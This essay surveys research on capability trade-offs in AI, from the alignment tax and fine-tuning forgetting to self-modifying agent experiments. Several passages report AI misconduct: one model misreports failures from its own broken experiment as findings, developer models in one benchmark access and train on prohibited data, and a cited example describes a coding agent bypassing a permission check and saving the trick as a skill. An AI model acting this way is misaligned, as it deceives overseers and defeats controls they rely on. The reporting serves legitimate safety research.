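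The proof sets a lower bound on the computation needed for one operation, matrix multiplication. It doesn't establish a conflict between two abilities, but it matters for trade-offs because it limits how much computation can be freed for other uses. For n = 10,000, the proof implies at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, while the obvious method uses a trillion multiplications. The proof doesn't show how much of that 2,000-fold gap practical programs can close, and Maier expects no change to everyday computing. A self-improving system could not get below the bound, but it could redesign its models to need fewer or smaller matrix multiplications.

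## Do AI abilities rise together or compete?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, as people do. Each model or person could still face a strict trade-off between abilities, and in 1986 two ecologists worked out when such a trade-off stays hidden.

### How unequal resources hide a conflict

Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong wanted to know why animals that reproduce more sometimes also survive better, when food that goes into eggs can't also maintain the body. In *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources*, they described each animal as acquiring a total amount of resources A, giving a share B of it to one trait and the rest to another. The two traits are then

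R = AB

S = A(1 − B)

For an animal with a fixed supply, this is a pure conflict, because every unit that R gains is one that S loses. Now suppose that A and B vary independently across animals, with means a and b. Since S = A − R, the covariance of the two traits is Cov(R, A) − Var(R), which works out as

Cov(R, S) = b(1 − b)Var(A) − Var(B)(a² + Var(A))

The traits are positively correlated whenever b(1 − b)Var(A) is greater than Var(B)(a² + Var(A)). The table shows two cases with a = 10 and b = 0.5.

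| Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.98 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −3.95 | −0.97 |

An animal that uses more of its food for one trait has less left for another. This trade-off is just as strict when animals differ mostly in how much food they find, but it is hard to see because the well-fed ones are better at both. It becomes visible when animals find similar amounts of food but divide it differently.

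Computing power is the closest AI counterpart of A. Released models' computing budgets differ by factors of thousands, but most companies want a broadly similar product, so the shares probably vary much less. If the standard deviation of B is 0.05, the correlation turns negative only when the standard deviation of A falls below about 1, a tenth of its mean. A fair test of whether abilities compete would therefore compare models with nearly the same budget.

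However, the formula assumes the conflict. Food that an animal uses to make an egg can't be used for anything else, but an hour of training on mathematics may also make a model better at physics. So the formula explains why a positive correlation can't rule out a trade-off in AI, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

### One general factor

Researchers use factor analysis to find a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many test scores. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors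 depends heavily on which tests and models researchers include.

Like a positive correlation, a strong general factor does not rule out trade-offs. In the example with a correlation of 0.78, one component accounts for 89% of the variance in the two traits, even though every animal faces a total trade-off between them.

The most useful recent data come from the research group Epoch AI, which found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If models had narrow talents, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

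Differences in resources could explain much of this agreement. Epoch AI warns that training compute and release date both correlate with general capability, so benchmarks that span many years will tend to agree. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common, and with so few, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

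### What is left after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores to see whether anything besides general capability matters. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the next best sum at right angles to it, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark listed a similar positive weight.

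The second component separated Claude models from the rest. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap one, so the component isn't just another measure of overall strength.

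The method guarantees the negative weights, so they are not by themselves evidence of a trade-off between agentic work and mathematics. If all the weights in the first component are positive, any component at right angles to it must have both positive and negative weights. For example, with two equally variable and positively correlated tests, the components are always their sum and their difference. A model can therefore score high on "Claudiness" and still be better at mathematics than every earlier model, though worse than expected from its general level.

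The second component was also only borderline significant. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which could well have affected the smaller components.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the dominant general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that rise together only because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

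In the contingent world, abilities don't inherently conflict, but developers must pay for each one separately. They can improve all of them at once if their budgets grow fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a budget quadruples, an ability whose share is halved still gets twice as much money. If spending stopped growing, competition between abilities could appear among models that had shown none before, unless better methods compensated.

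### Equal scores, different abilities

The leading labs now have roughly comparable resources, which makes comparing their best models fairer. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no maximum, and its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks the index down by subject for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 166 overall to Fable's 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering.

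Neither model dominates the other, like designs A and B in the first section's toy case. Different allocations of similar budgets would produce this pattern, but so would differences in the two companies' data, methods and priorities, even if there were no conflict between abilities. Two models are also too few to calculate a correlation.

The index also misses some large differences between models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded their work against the standard for Epoch's employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the work tasks Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra, which averaged 65%. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

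Three weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported the same score, 65%, for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The gap therefore opened between one pair of releases and the next, too quickly to be a fixed feature of either company's designs. These averages can also understate progress, because Epoch AI drops a task once a model can do it. It had already removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right the first time.

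In the October round, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A self-improvement loop that often relied on confident conclusions from broken experiments like this one would waste much of its extra speed.

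In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check, and open-ended ones. They had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks, on which AI does best.

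Such a gap can grow while models improve at both kinds of task, and results on paid freelance work suggest that this is happening. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on this messier work, using real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human graders decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Part of the increase may come from better scaffolds around the newer models.

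The gap would count as a trade-off if training on checkable tasks made a model's judgement worse. To find out, researchers have to compare the same model before and after that training. This comparison also avoids van Noordwijk and de Jong's problem, because both versions start with the same resources.

### An older dispute about accuracy and robustness

Computer vision had a similar argument several years ago. Image classifiers can be fooled by changes too small for people to notice, and training them to resist such attacks usually makes them less accurate on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this can be unavoidable. In their example, one reliable feature matches the right answer a fraction p of the time. Many weak features together give an almost perfect answer, but an attacker can reverse them all. Any classifier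 that is wrong on a fraction δ of ordinary cases can then be right on at most

δp/(1 − p)

of the cases under attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary cases gets at most 19% right under attack. One that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% in both.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between real images of different classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, any two images from different classes differed by more than 0.2 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attacks change each value by at most 0.031, so the attacked versions of two classes never overlap, and some classifier could be both accurate and robust on these images. The proof that a conflict could exist was correct, but the conflict in practice came from how people trained their classifiers.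 Researchers still had to find a better classifier, though, and training for robustness continued to reduce accuracy.

### The alignment tax

The best-known trade-off within language models is the alignment tax, a loss of capability caused by training a model to be safe or to follow instructions. It matters for recursive self-improvement because a lab that must choose between safer models and models that are better at AI research may be tempted to skip safety training.

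Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found that training GPT-3 to follow instructions lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the new training removed most of the drop. The same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness made small models worse on standard language tests but large ones better.

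Safety training again reduced ability in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of safety data on a model that reasoned well but gave harmful answers to about 60% of dangerous requests. Training on examples that reasoned at length about safety cut harmful answers to about 31% and lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by about 7 points. Training on examples that refused after a single short thought cut harmful answers to under 1% but lowered accuracy by about 31 points. A developer choosing between only these two methods would have to accept less accurate reasoning to get a safer model.

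Later that year, Xue and Mirzasoleiman showed in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that much of this loss was avoidable. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original numbers fixed and adds a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-4 correction to it is the product of a 4,096-by-4 matrix and a 4-by-4,096 one, so it has only 32,768 numbers to train, or 0.2% as many.

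Xue and Mirzasoleiman used LoRA to train reasoning models on refusals. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, but kept their performance in mathematics, science and coding. They argue that a small correction interferes less with the weights used for reasoning. This fits the earlier geometry, in which changes at right angles don't conflict. But refusing is a fairly simple skill, so the result might not carry over to safety training that requires more judgement, such as teaching a model to report its own mistakes.

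### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Training a model on any new task, not just safety, can make it lose old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model the same skill. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and learns from a score. The two methods reached similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities.

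The reason seems to be how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour. Suppose that a model's answers to a new kind of problem are wrong 60% of the time, correct by method X 30% of the time, and correct by method Y 10% of the time. Many different models would get every answer right, and one common measure of their distance from the original is

D = Σ p_new ln(p_new / p_old)

where the sum runs over the kinds of answer.

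| After training, the model uses | Distance D |
|---|---|
| X 75% of the time and Y 25% | 0.92 |
| Only X | 1.20 |
| Only Y | 2.30 |

If the model imitates a textbook that uses only Y, it moves two and a half times as far as it needs to. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a nearby solution.

In a small test case, a related measure of distance on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method Shenfeld and colleagues used. For language models, the figure was 71%. For the small case, they also built a set of correct examples that kept the distance as short as possible. Supervised training on these examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the forgetting came mostly from the model moving farther than necessary, rather than from supervised learning itself or, still less,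 from the new skill.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues apply this finding in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They show a model an expert's example and have it teach a copy of itself that hasn't seen the example. The copy practises on its own answers, which keeps it close to its original behaviour. It learned new tasks better and forgot less than with ordinary supervised training, which is a Pareto improvement in the training method.

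Models may still forget abilities that nobody tests. Some new skills may also require a model to move far from its starting point, and the correlation between distance and forgetting suggests that learning these skills would cause the most forgetting. But the usual loss from fine-tuning is closer to mutation accumulation in bacteria, where unused traits decay, than to antagonistic pleiotropy, where a change that improves one trait harms another, because learning the new skill doesn't require losing the old one.

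### Fewer kinds of answer

Reinforcement learning has a cost of its own. It can make a model more likely to be right on the first try but less likely to find a rare solution in many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts, called pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the easy problem and lowers it to zero on the hard one. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the easy one.

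*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they came from. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one comparison, a base model and its trained version each made 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four more.

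Luck could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the correct answers to the hardest problems and found valid solutions, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The loss of variety matters most to a system that can make many attempts and check them automatically. Much of the AI research done by machines now works this way. An agent that proposes the same three ideas every time will improve a program quickly and then get stuck, even if each idea is more reliable than before.

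But a reward for correct answers doesn't require a model to give up variety. In the earlier example, with correct methods X and Y, every mixture of the two earns the same reward. If training also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the best solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor relative to wrong ones. With a factor of 10, X rises from 30% to 65%, Y rises from 10% to 22%, and wrong answers fall from 60% to 13%.

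Practical training departs from this ideal because a model learns only from the answers it produces. If it makes eight attempts at a problem, there is a 43% chance that none of them uses Y. When that happens, only X is reinforced in that round, and Y becomes even rarer.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that longer and more varied training can overcome much of the problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They penalized it for moving too far from a reference version, and replaced that reference from time to time so learning could continue. Success on the first attempt rose by an average of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it was given.

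The trade-off remained on some tasks, mostly in mathematics, where first-attempt scores rose while the success rate over 128 attempts fell. These tended to be tasks that the original model already did well. One would expect this near a Pareto front, but a better way of rewarding rare solutions might still improve both measures.

### The falling cost of a given score

Letting a model think longer usually makes its answers better but more expensive, so score and cost conflict in every current model. At any moment, the models on sale form a Pareto front, where buyers can get a higher score only by paying more. The front has been moving quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 task would cost $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two.

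Individual benchmarks vary widely around this average. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall decline of about five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of it to better algorithms. The rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. A company that accepts a lower profit moves the Pareto front for its customers without technical progress, so the threefold figure better measures how fast redesign is easing the conflict between performance and cost.

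Even threefold annual progress would quickly offset many of the losses in this section. If keeping two abilities together took twice the computing power, that rate of progress would make up for it in less than eight months.

OpenAI's recent models show the Pareto front moving within a few months. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and records what each task costs. The table gives each model's score relative to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger and more expensive model. Its data come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

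| Model | Score relative to GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −6 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −5 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | about equal | about $0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | $3.26 |

Each version of Sol is a Pareto improvement on the one before in score and cost. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of its cost per task. GPT-6.1 Sol also answered more factual questions correctly than GPT-6 Sol and guessed less often when it didn't know the answer, though these two goals could easily conflict. Its hallucination rate, which measures this guessing, fell from 60% to 54%.

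If coding is included as a third objective, the step from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol is no longer a Pareto improvement. GPT-6.1 Sol had gained 3 points on a separate index of coding agents, and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol lost 3. The drop came mainly from a 14-point fall on a test of questions about code, where the new model more often left out key facts. This looks like the yeast whose second mutation reversed part of the first one's gain. But OpenAI changed many things between the two releases, and nobody outside the company knows whether the better general score required the loss in coding or the next version could have both.

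## What happens when AI systems modify themselves repeatedly?

Researchers now run a version of experimental evolution on AI agents. They start with one agent, have a model propose a change to its code or training, and score the new version on a set of tasks. Then they discard it or keep it as a possible parent, and repeat this dozens of times. Most of these experiments change only the scaffold around a language model, so they cover a small part of how companies build better AI. But the researchers record every version, so they can see how long the gains last and what gets worse in exchange.

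### An agent that edits its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. Its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. In each of 80 rounds, an agent examined the logs of its own attempts at coding problems, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the new version still worked and could still edit code, it joined an archive. Any agent in the archive could become the next parent, but those with high scores and few offspring were more likely to be chosen.

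The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, so picking the top scorer on a small test had overstated its ability.

Progress towards the best SWE-bench agent was uneven. At iterations 4 and 56, the new version scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier agent. Some of each drop could be noise, because a score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Still, a search that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both versions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder, and the results were worse.

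They also tested the evolved agents in settings that had played no part in the search.

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Every score went up, which is good evidence against a strict conflict between these tasks. Specializing did involve a small trade-off. An agent that evolved only on Python problems was slightly better at Python, but worse at other languages, than one that evolved on problems in all the languages. It was still much better at those other languages than the first agent.

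All of these tests measure coding. The search rewarded only the share of problems solved, so it did not select for low running cost, speed or safety. One feature it found was attempting a problem several times and having a model choose the best answer, which probably makes each solution more expensive.

### Improving the part that makes improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so a better coder should also be better at improving itself. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not get this benefit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which each agent has one part that does the task and another that can rewrite the whole agent, including this second part. The language model, the tasks and the rules for choosing which agents to modify stay fixed.

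A single run improved two unrelated abilities: predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Median prediction accuracy rose from 0 to 71%, and the robotics score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The zero is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. An agent that failed an early test in either field got no credit for the remaining tasks in both fields, so the search couldn't abandon one ability to improve the other.

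One agent's saved notes include an apparent trade-off between two versions. Version 55 recognized 38% of the accepted papers and 88% of the rejected ones, while version 64 recognized 64% and 58%, so neither was better on both measures. Better judgement reduces both kinds of mistake, but a reviewer can always trade one kind for the other by being stricter or more lenient. The two versions had overall accuracies of 63% and 61%, well below the 71% that the best agents typically reached on separate test papers, so the search probably did more than adjust the reviewer's strictness.

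One experiment tested the rewriting part in a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. With the original rewriting part, accuracy typically did not improve over 50 rounds. With a rewriting part that had already evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, it rose by 63 percentage points. Moving only the rewriting part gave nearly the same gain (62 points), so the benefit did not come from skill at the old tasks. What these agents had learned included tracking their results and keeping notes on what had worked.

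The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs where the agents could keep rewriting themselves. Agents with this head start performed well sooner, but after 200 rounds they reached 64%, compared with 61% for those starting from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues accept that they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement.

### A large first step

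*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading AI models the job of an agent developer. Each received a small nine-billion-parameter language model, a crude scaffold, four graphics processors and 24 hours. It could rewrite the scaffold, retrain the small model or do both, and it could spend $100 on a larger model's help in making training examples. The agents they built had to handle five kinds of task, from repairing software to telephone-company customer service. Each developer model made three runs on each kind of task, for a total of 75 runs.

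The average score started at 1.1%. GPT-6 Astra raised it to 31.2%, Claude Opus 5 to 24.2%, and the weakest of the five, Kimi K3, to 7.9%. But most of the improvement came at the start. In 25 of the 28 improving runs where an audit found no rule-breaking, the first rise was the largest. The first version that a developer model tested typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain.

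This is partly due to the set-up. Xiao and colleagues deliberately began with poor scaffolds, some of which cut off long outputs or accepted commands only in a strict format. Fixing such obvious faults can raise a score from almost nothing in one step, but later steps cannot repeat those fixes.

New records also became rarer. In runs with at least five versions, the share of versions that set a new best fell by more than half between the first and second halves of the work after version 1. Records would become rarer even if every version were a random draw of the same average quality, so the decline alone doesn't show that a system is approaching its limit. The tenth such draw has a one in ten chance of being the best so far. In a run of eleven, we would expect 1.45 new records from versions 2 to 6 and 0.57 from versions 7 to 11, a drop of 61%. Xiao and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling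 the order of the versions. Early versions set more records than chance would predict, but later ones did not, so by then the developer models had stopped learning much from their results.

The data show diminishing returns, but they can't show whether there was also a trade-off, with later gains harming something else, because each run tried to raise only one score. The small model had not reached its limit, since a version that its makers had trained to follow instructions averaged 37.4% with a good scaffold. That version scored 46% on terminal tasks, where GPT-6 Astra's agents averaged 24%. Its makers presumably used far more computing power than four processors can supply in a day, so these scores don't prove that the developer models could have matched it.

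Some of the difficulty comes from how the two parts fit together. In one run, GPT-6 Astra tested these combinations on the same 51 tasks, which involved operating apps.

| Scaffold | Small model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Untrained | 30 |
| Earlier | First training | 35 |
| Revised | Untrained | 38 |
| Revised | First training | 34 |
| Revised | Second training | 42 |

The first round of training helped with the earlier scaffold and hurt with the revised one. Starting from the second row, revising the scaffold alone loses one task, while revising it and retraining the model gains seven. These differences are small for a single test of 51 tasks, but other results also show that the effect of changing the scaffold or the model depends on the other. Across 35 agents with retrained models, switching to the good reference scaffold cut the average score from 19.8% to 2.6%, although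 the same switch helped the instruction-trained model. In the longest run, both late improvements came from revising the scaffold and then retraining the model to suit it. Each improvement took more than one change, as with the yeast clones that escaped a trade-off through several mutations.

The weaker developer models also had poor judgement. Qwen3.8-max kept adding data and retraining when its results showed no benefit, while GPT-6 Astra dropped training after a single comparison in which training had lowered the score. This fits the view that limits other than trade-offs are slowing self-improvement. A developer model with better judgement could relax this limit.

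### Evaluators that evolve too

A fixed test loses its value once agents master it, and some work, such as writing research papers, may have no good test at all. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. "Red Queen" refers to the hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

A run is divided into periods. A single evaluator grades all the work in each period, so scores remain comparable. Meanwhile, the program tests rival evaluators on examples with known answers, such as code changes that people had accepted or rejected. If one of them does better than the current evaluator, the program uses it for the next period and deletes every score that depended on the old one.

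On a benchmark of long software tasks, a coder that evolved with a code reviewer solved 82.1% of the test problems, and one from a similar search without the reviewer solved 75.0%. GPT-6 Astra, the model inside both coders, solved 68.8% with an ordinary scaffold. The evolved coders' scores are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test had only 28 problems and that the coder evolved with a reviewer solved two more than the other.

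About 83% of the accepted changes affected code that the coder and reviewer shared. This shows how two abilities can improve together when they depend on the same parts, though it doesn't prove that each change helped both.

The experiments also compare specialists with generalists. The agent with the best average at writing and reviewing papers got 38.8% of its papers past a panel of AI reviewers. The best specialist writer got 40.5% past the panel, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the search that found the specialist used five times as many tokens. The gap was larger for mathematical proofs, where a specialist averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a generalist averaged 3.73. The search for that specialist had also run for longer, so generality may not explain the difference.

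Iacob and colleagues did find one conflict, between a reviewer's accuracy and its equal treatment of AI-written and human papers. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. They therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated both kinds about equally, but its accuracy was 80%, lower than that of the more lenient reviewer. They had built some of this loss into the objective, and they did not show that equal treatment always reduces accuracy.

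### Better and cheaper at once

Most self-modifying agents evolve to get high scores, whatever the cost. Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, included both in the objective. His program, RoboPhD, has a strong model write complete agents, which can call any of nine language models at different prices. It compares them on small batches of problems using the score

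S = (100/n) × [number correct − max(0, (c − τ)/λ)]

Here n is the number of problems in the batch, c is the average cost per problem, τ is the target cost, and λ is the overspend that counts as one wrong answer. Some tasks give partial credit. Suppose a batch has 20 problems, the target is 5 cents and λ is half a cent. An agent that solves 17 problems at 6 cents each loses the equivalent of two correct answers and scores 75. An agent that solves 16 at 5 cents each scores 80.

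| Task and system | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Finding papers, best rival | 0.433 | $0.355 |
| Finding papers, best evolved agent | 0.501 | $0.232 |
| Data-science code, highest-scoring rival | 0.849 | $0.247 |
| Data-science code, best evolved agent | 0.873 | $0.054 |

In both tasks, the evolved agent is a Pareto improvement on its rival. Evolved agents took every place on the public Pareto front for finding papers, and all but one for data-science code, where a commercial system called Button remained. The costs exclude the evolution itself, which cost between $34 and $368 per run. Even the most expensive run would pay for itself after about 3,000 searches, at a saving of about 12 cents each.

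The winning paper finder's combination of models worked because no single model had to be good at everything. A strong model planned, a cheap one graded hundreds of candidates and a mid-priced one rechecked the best. When Borthwick repeated the run with only one model, the score fell from 0.510 to 0.493 with the cheap model and to 0.459 with the mid-priced one. He used a different judge for this comparison.

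Within each run, however, the agents' scores and costs rose together. Borthwick found this in all four runs he checked, at five points each. The pattern may not reflect a trade-off, because the objective did not penalize spending below the target and so gave the program no incentive to save money there.

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compared an earlier version of the program with two other search methods. The results suggest that self-improvement methods can also suit some tasks better than others. The earlier version won on three of four tasks but lost on one that needed fewer than 90 lines of code and no language model, where small adjustments may work better than new designs.

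### What the score leaves out

Borthwick's agents also used resources that the score didn't measure. In one run, submitting longer evidence for each paper raised the score but also increased the cost of the AI judge. After he limited the evidence to 2,500 characters, the average length fell from 1,257 to 840. In another case, he had told the program that he didn't expect the time limit to matter. It produced an agent that made so many slow searches that it lost 21 points by running out of time.

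An equation that George Price published in 1972 shows how selection can worsen a property that nobody scores. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses it to introduce the biological theory of selection. If f is the number of offspring an agent gets and z is any other property, such as safety, the average of z changes in each generation by

Cov(f, z)/f̄ + the average change from parent to offspring

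where f̄ is the average of f, and parents with more offspring count for more in the second term. For example, suppose half of the agents score 40 on the benchmark and 90 on safety, while the other half score 60 and 80. If offspring are proportional to benchmark scores, 40% of the next generation comes from the first group and 60% from the second. Average safety falls from 85 to 84. If each redesign also lowers safety by 2 points because nobody checks it, the average falls to 82.

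Neither loss requires a Pareto front. An agent that scores 60 on the benchmark and 90 on safety might be easy to build, but the loop isn't set up to search for it. The second loss, which resembles mutation accumulation in bacteria, would occur even if benchmark scores and safety were unrelated.

Variety can disappear in the same way when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. Suppose two methods always solve a problem, and in each round the model learns to copy the mix of methods in eight of its own correct answers. Those eight answers will often over-represent one method by chance. On average, the probability that two answers use different methods falls by an eighth per round, so after ten rounds it is about 26% of its original value. Accuracy stays at 100% throughout, so a test of accuracy alone would not detect the loss.

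There is evidence of such losses in real models, though much of it concerns cruder loops. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review work on "model collapse", in which successive generations of models train partly on text from earlier ones and their output becomes less varied. They also report that models often perform worse when asked to revise their own reasoning without outside feedback. These loops fail even on the main objective, so they are better evidence of the effects of poor feedback than of trade-offs. The loss of variety that reinforcement learning can cause is a closer match to a trade-off.

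Safety could erode for similar reasons. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check to finish a task. If the agent stores the trick as a reusable skill and scores well, later versions may use it, and a new model trained on their work may learn it. Here training for capability weakens safety, the reverse of the alignment tax. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards. But they caution that many of the failures they review do not show harm building up over successive updates. The worry is well founded, but there is still little evidence that measures safety erosion over long self-improvement loops.

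In 22 of CoEvoBench's 75 runs, the developer model accessed data that the rules prohibited, and in six of those it also trained on the data. GPT-6 Astra, which built the best agents, never broke these rules, and Claude Opus 5, the second best, broke them in two of its 15 runs. The three weaker models accounted for the other 20. Among these five models, at least, skill at building agents did not conflict with following the rules.

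### Selecting for several things at once

Adding safety or variety to the selection rule should prevent many of these losses, but it slows progress. If 90% of the changes that improve an agent's main score pass any given safety check, only 35% pass ten independent checks, so the search needs 2.9 times as many proposals for each accepted change. The search can make up for this by running longer when the agent is far from a Pareto front, but close to one, the share that passes would approach zero, and more proposals of the same kind would hardly help.

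How a developer combines the scores also matters. A simple sum lets a big gain in one score offset a loss in another, while a minimum standard does not. Borthwick saw the difference when he varied λ, which sets the penalty for overspending. In an early run with λ at a third of the target cost, the evolved agent exceeded the budget by 14% because the gain outweighed the penalty. With λ at a tenth of the target or less, none of the 23 runs produced an agent that exceeded the budget.

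Small losses can still go unnoticed. A score near 50% on a 50-task test has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 3-point drop can't be distinguished from luck. Ten such drops would add up to 30 points. Developers therefore need to compare each new version with a much older one as well as with the version it was built from, and to keep some tests out of the selection process.

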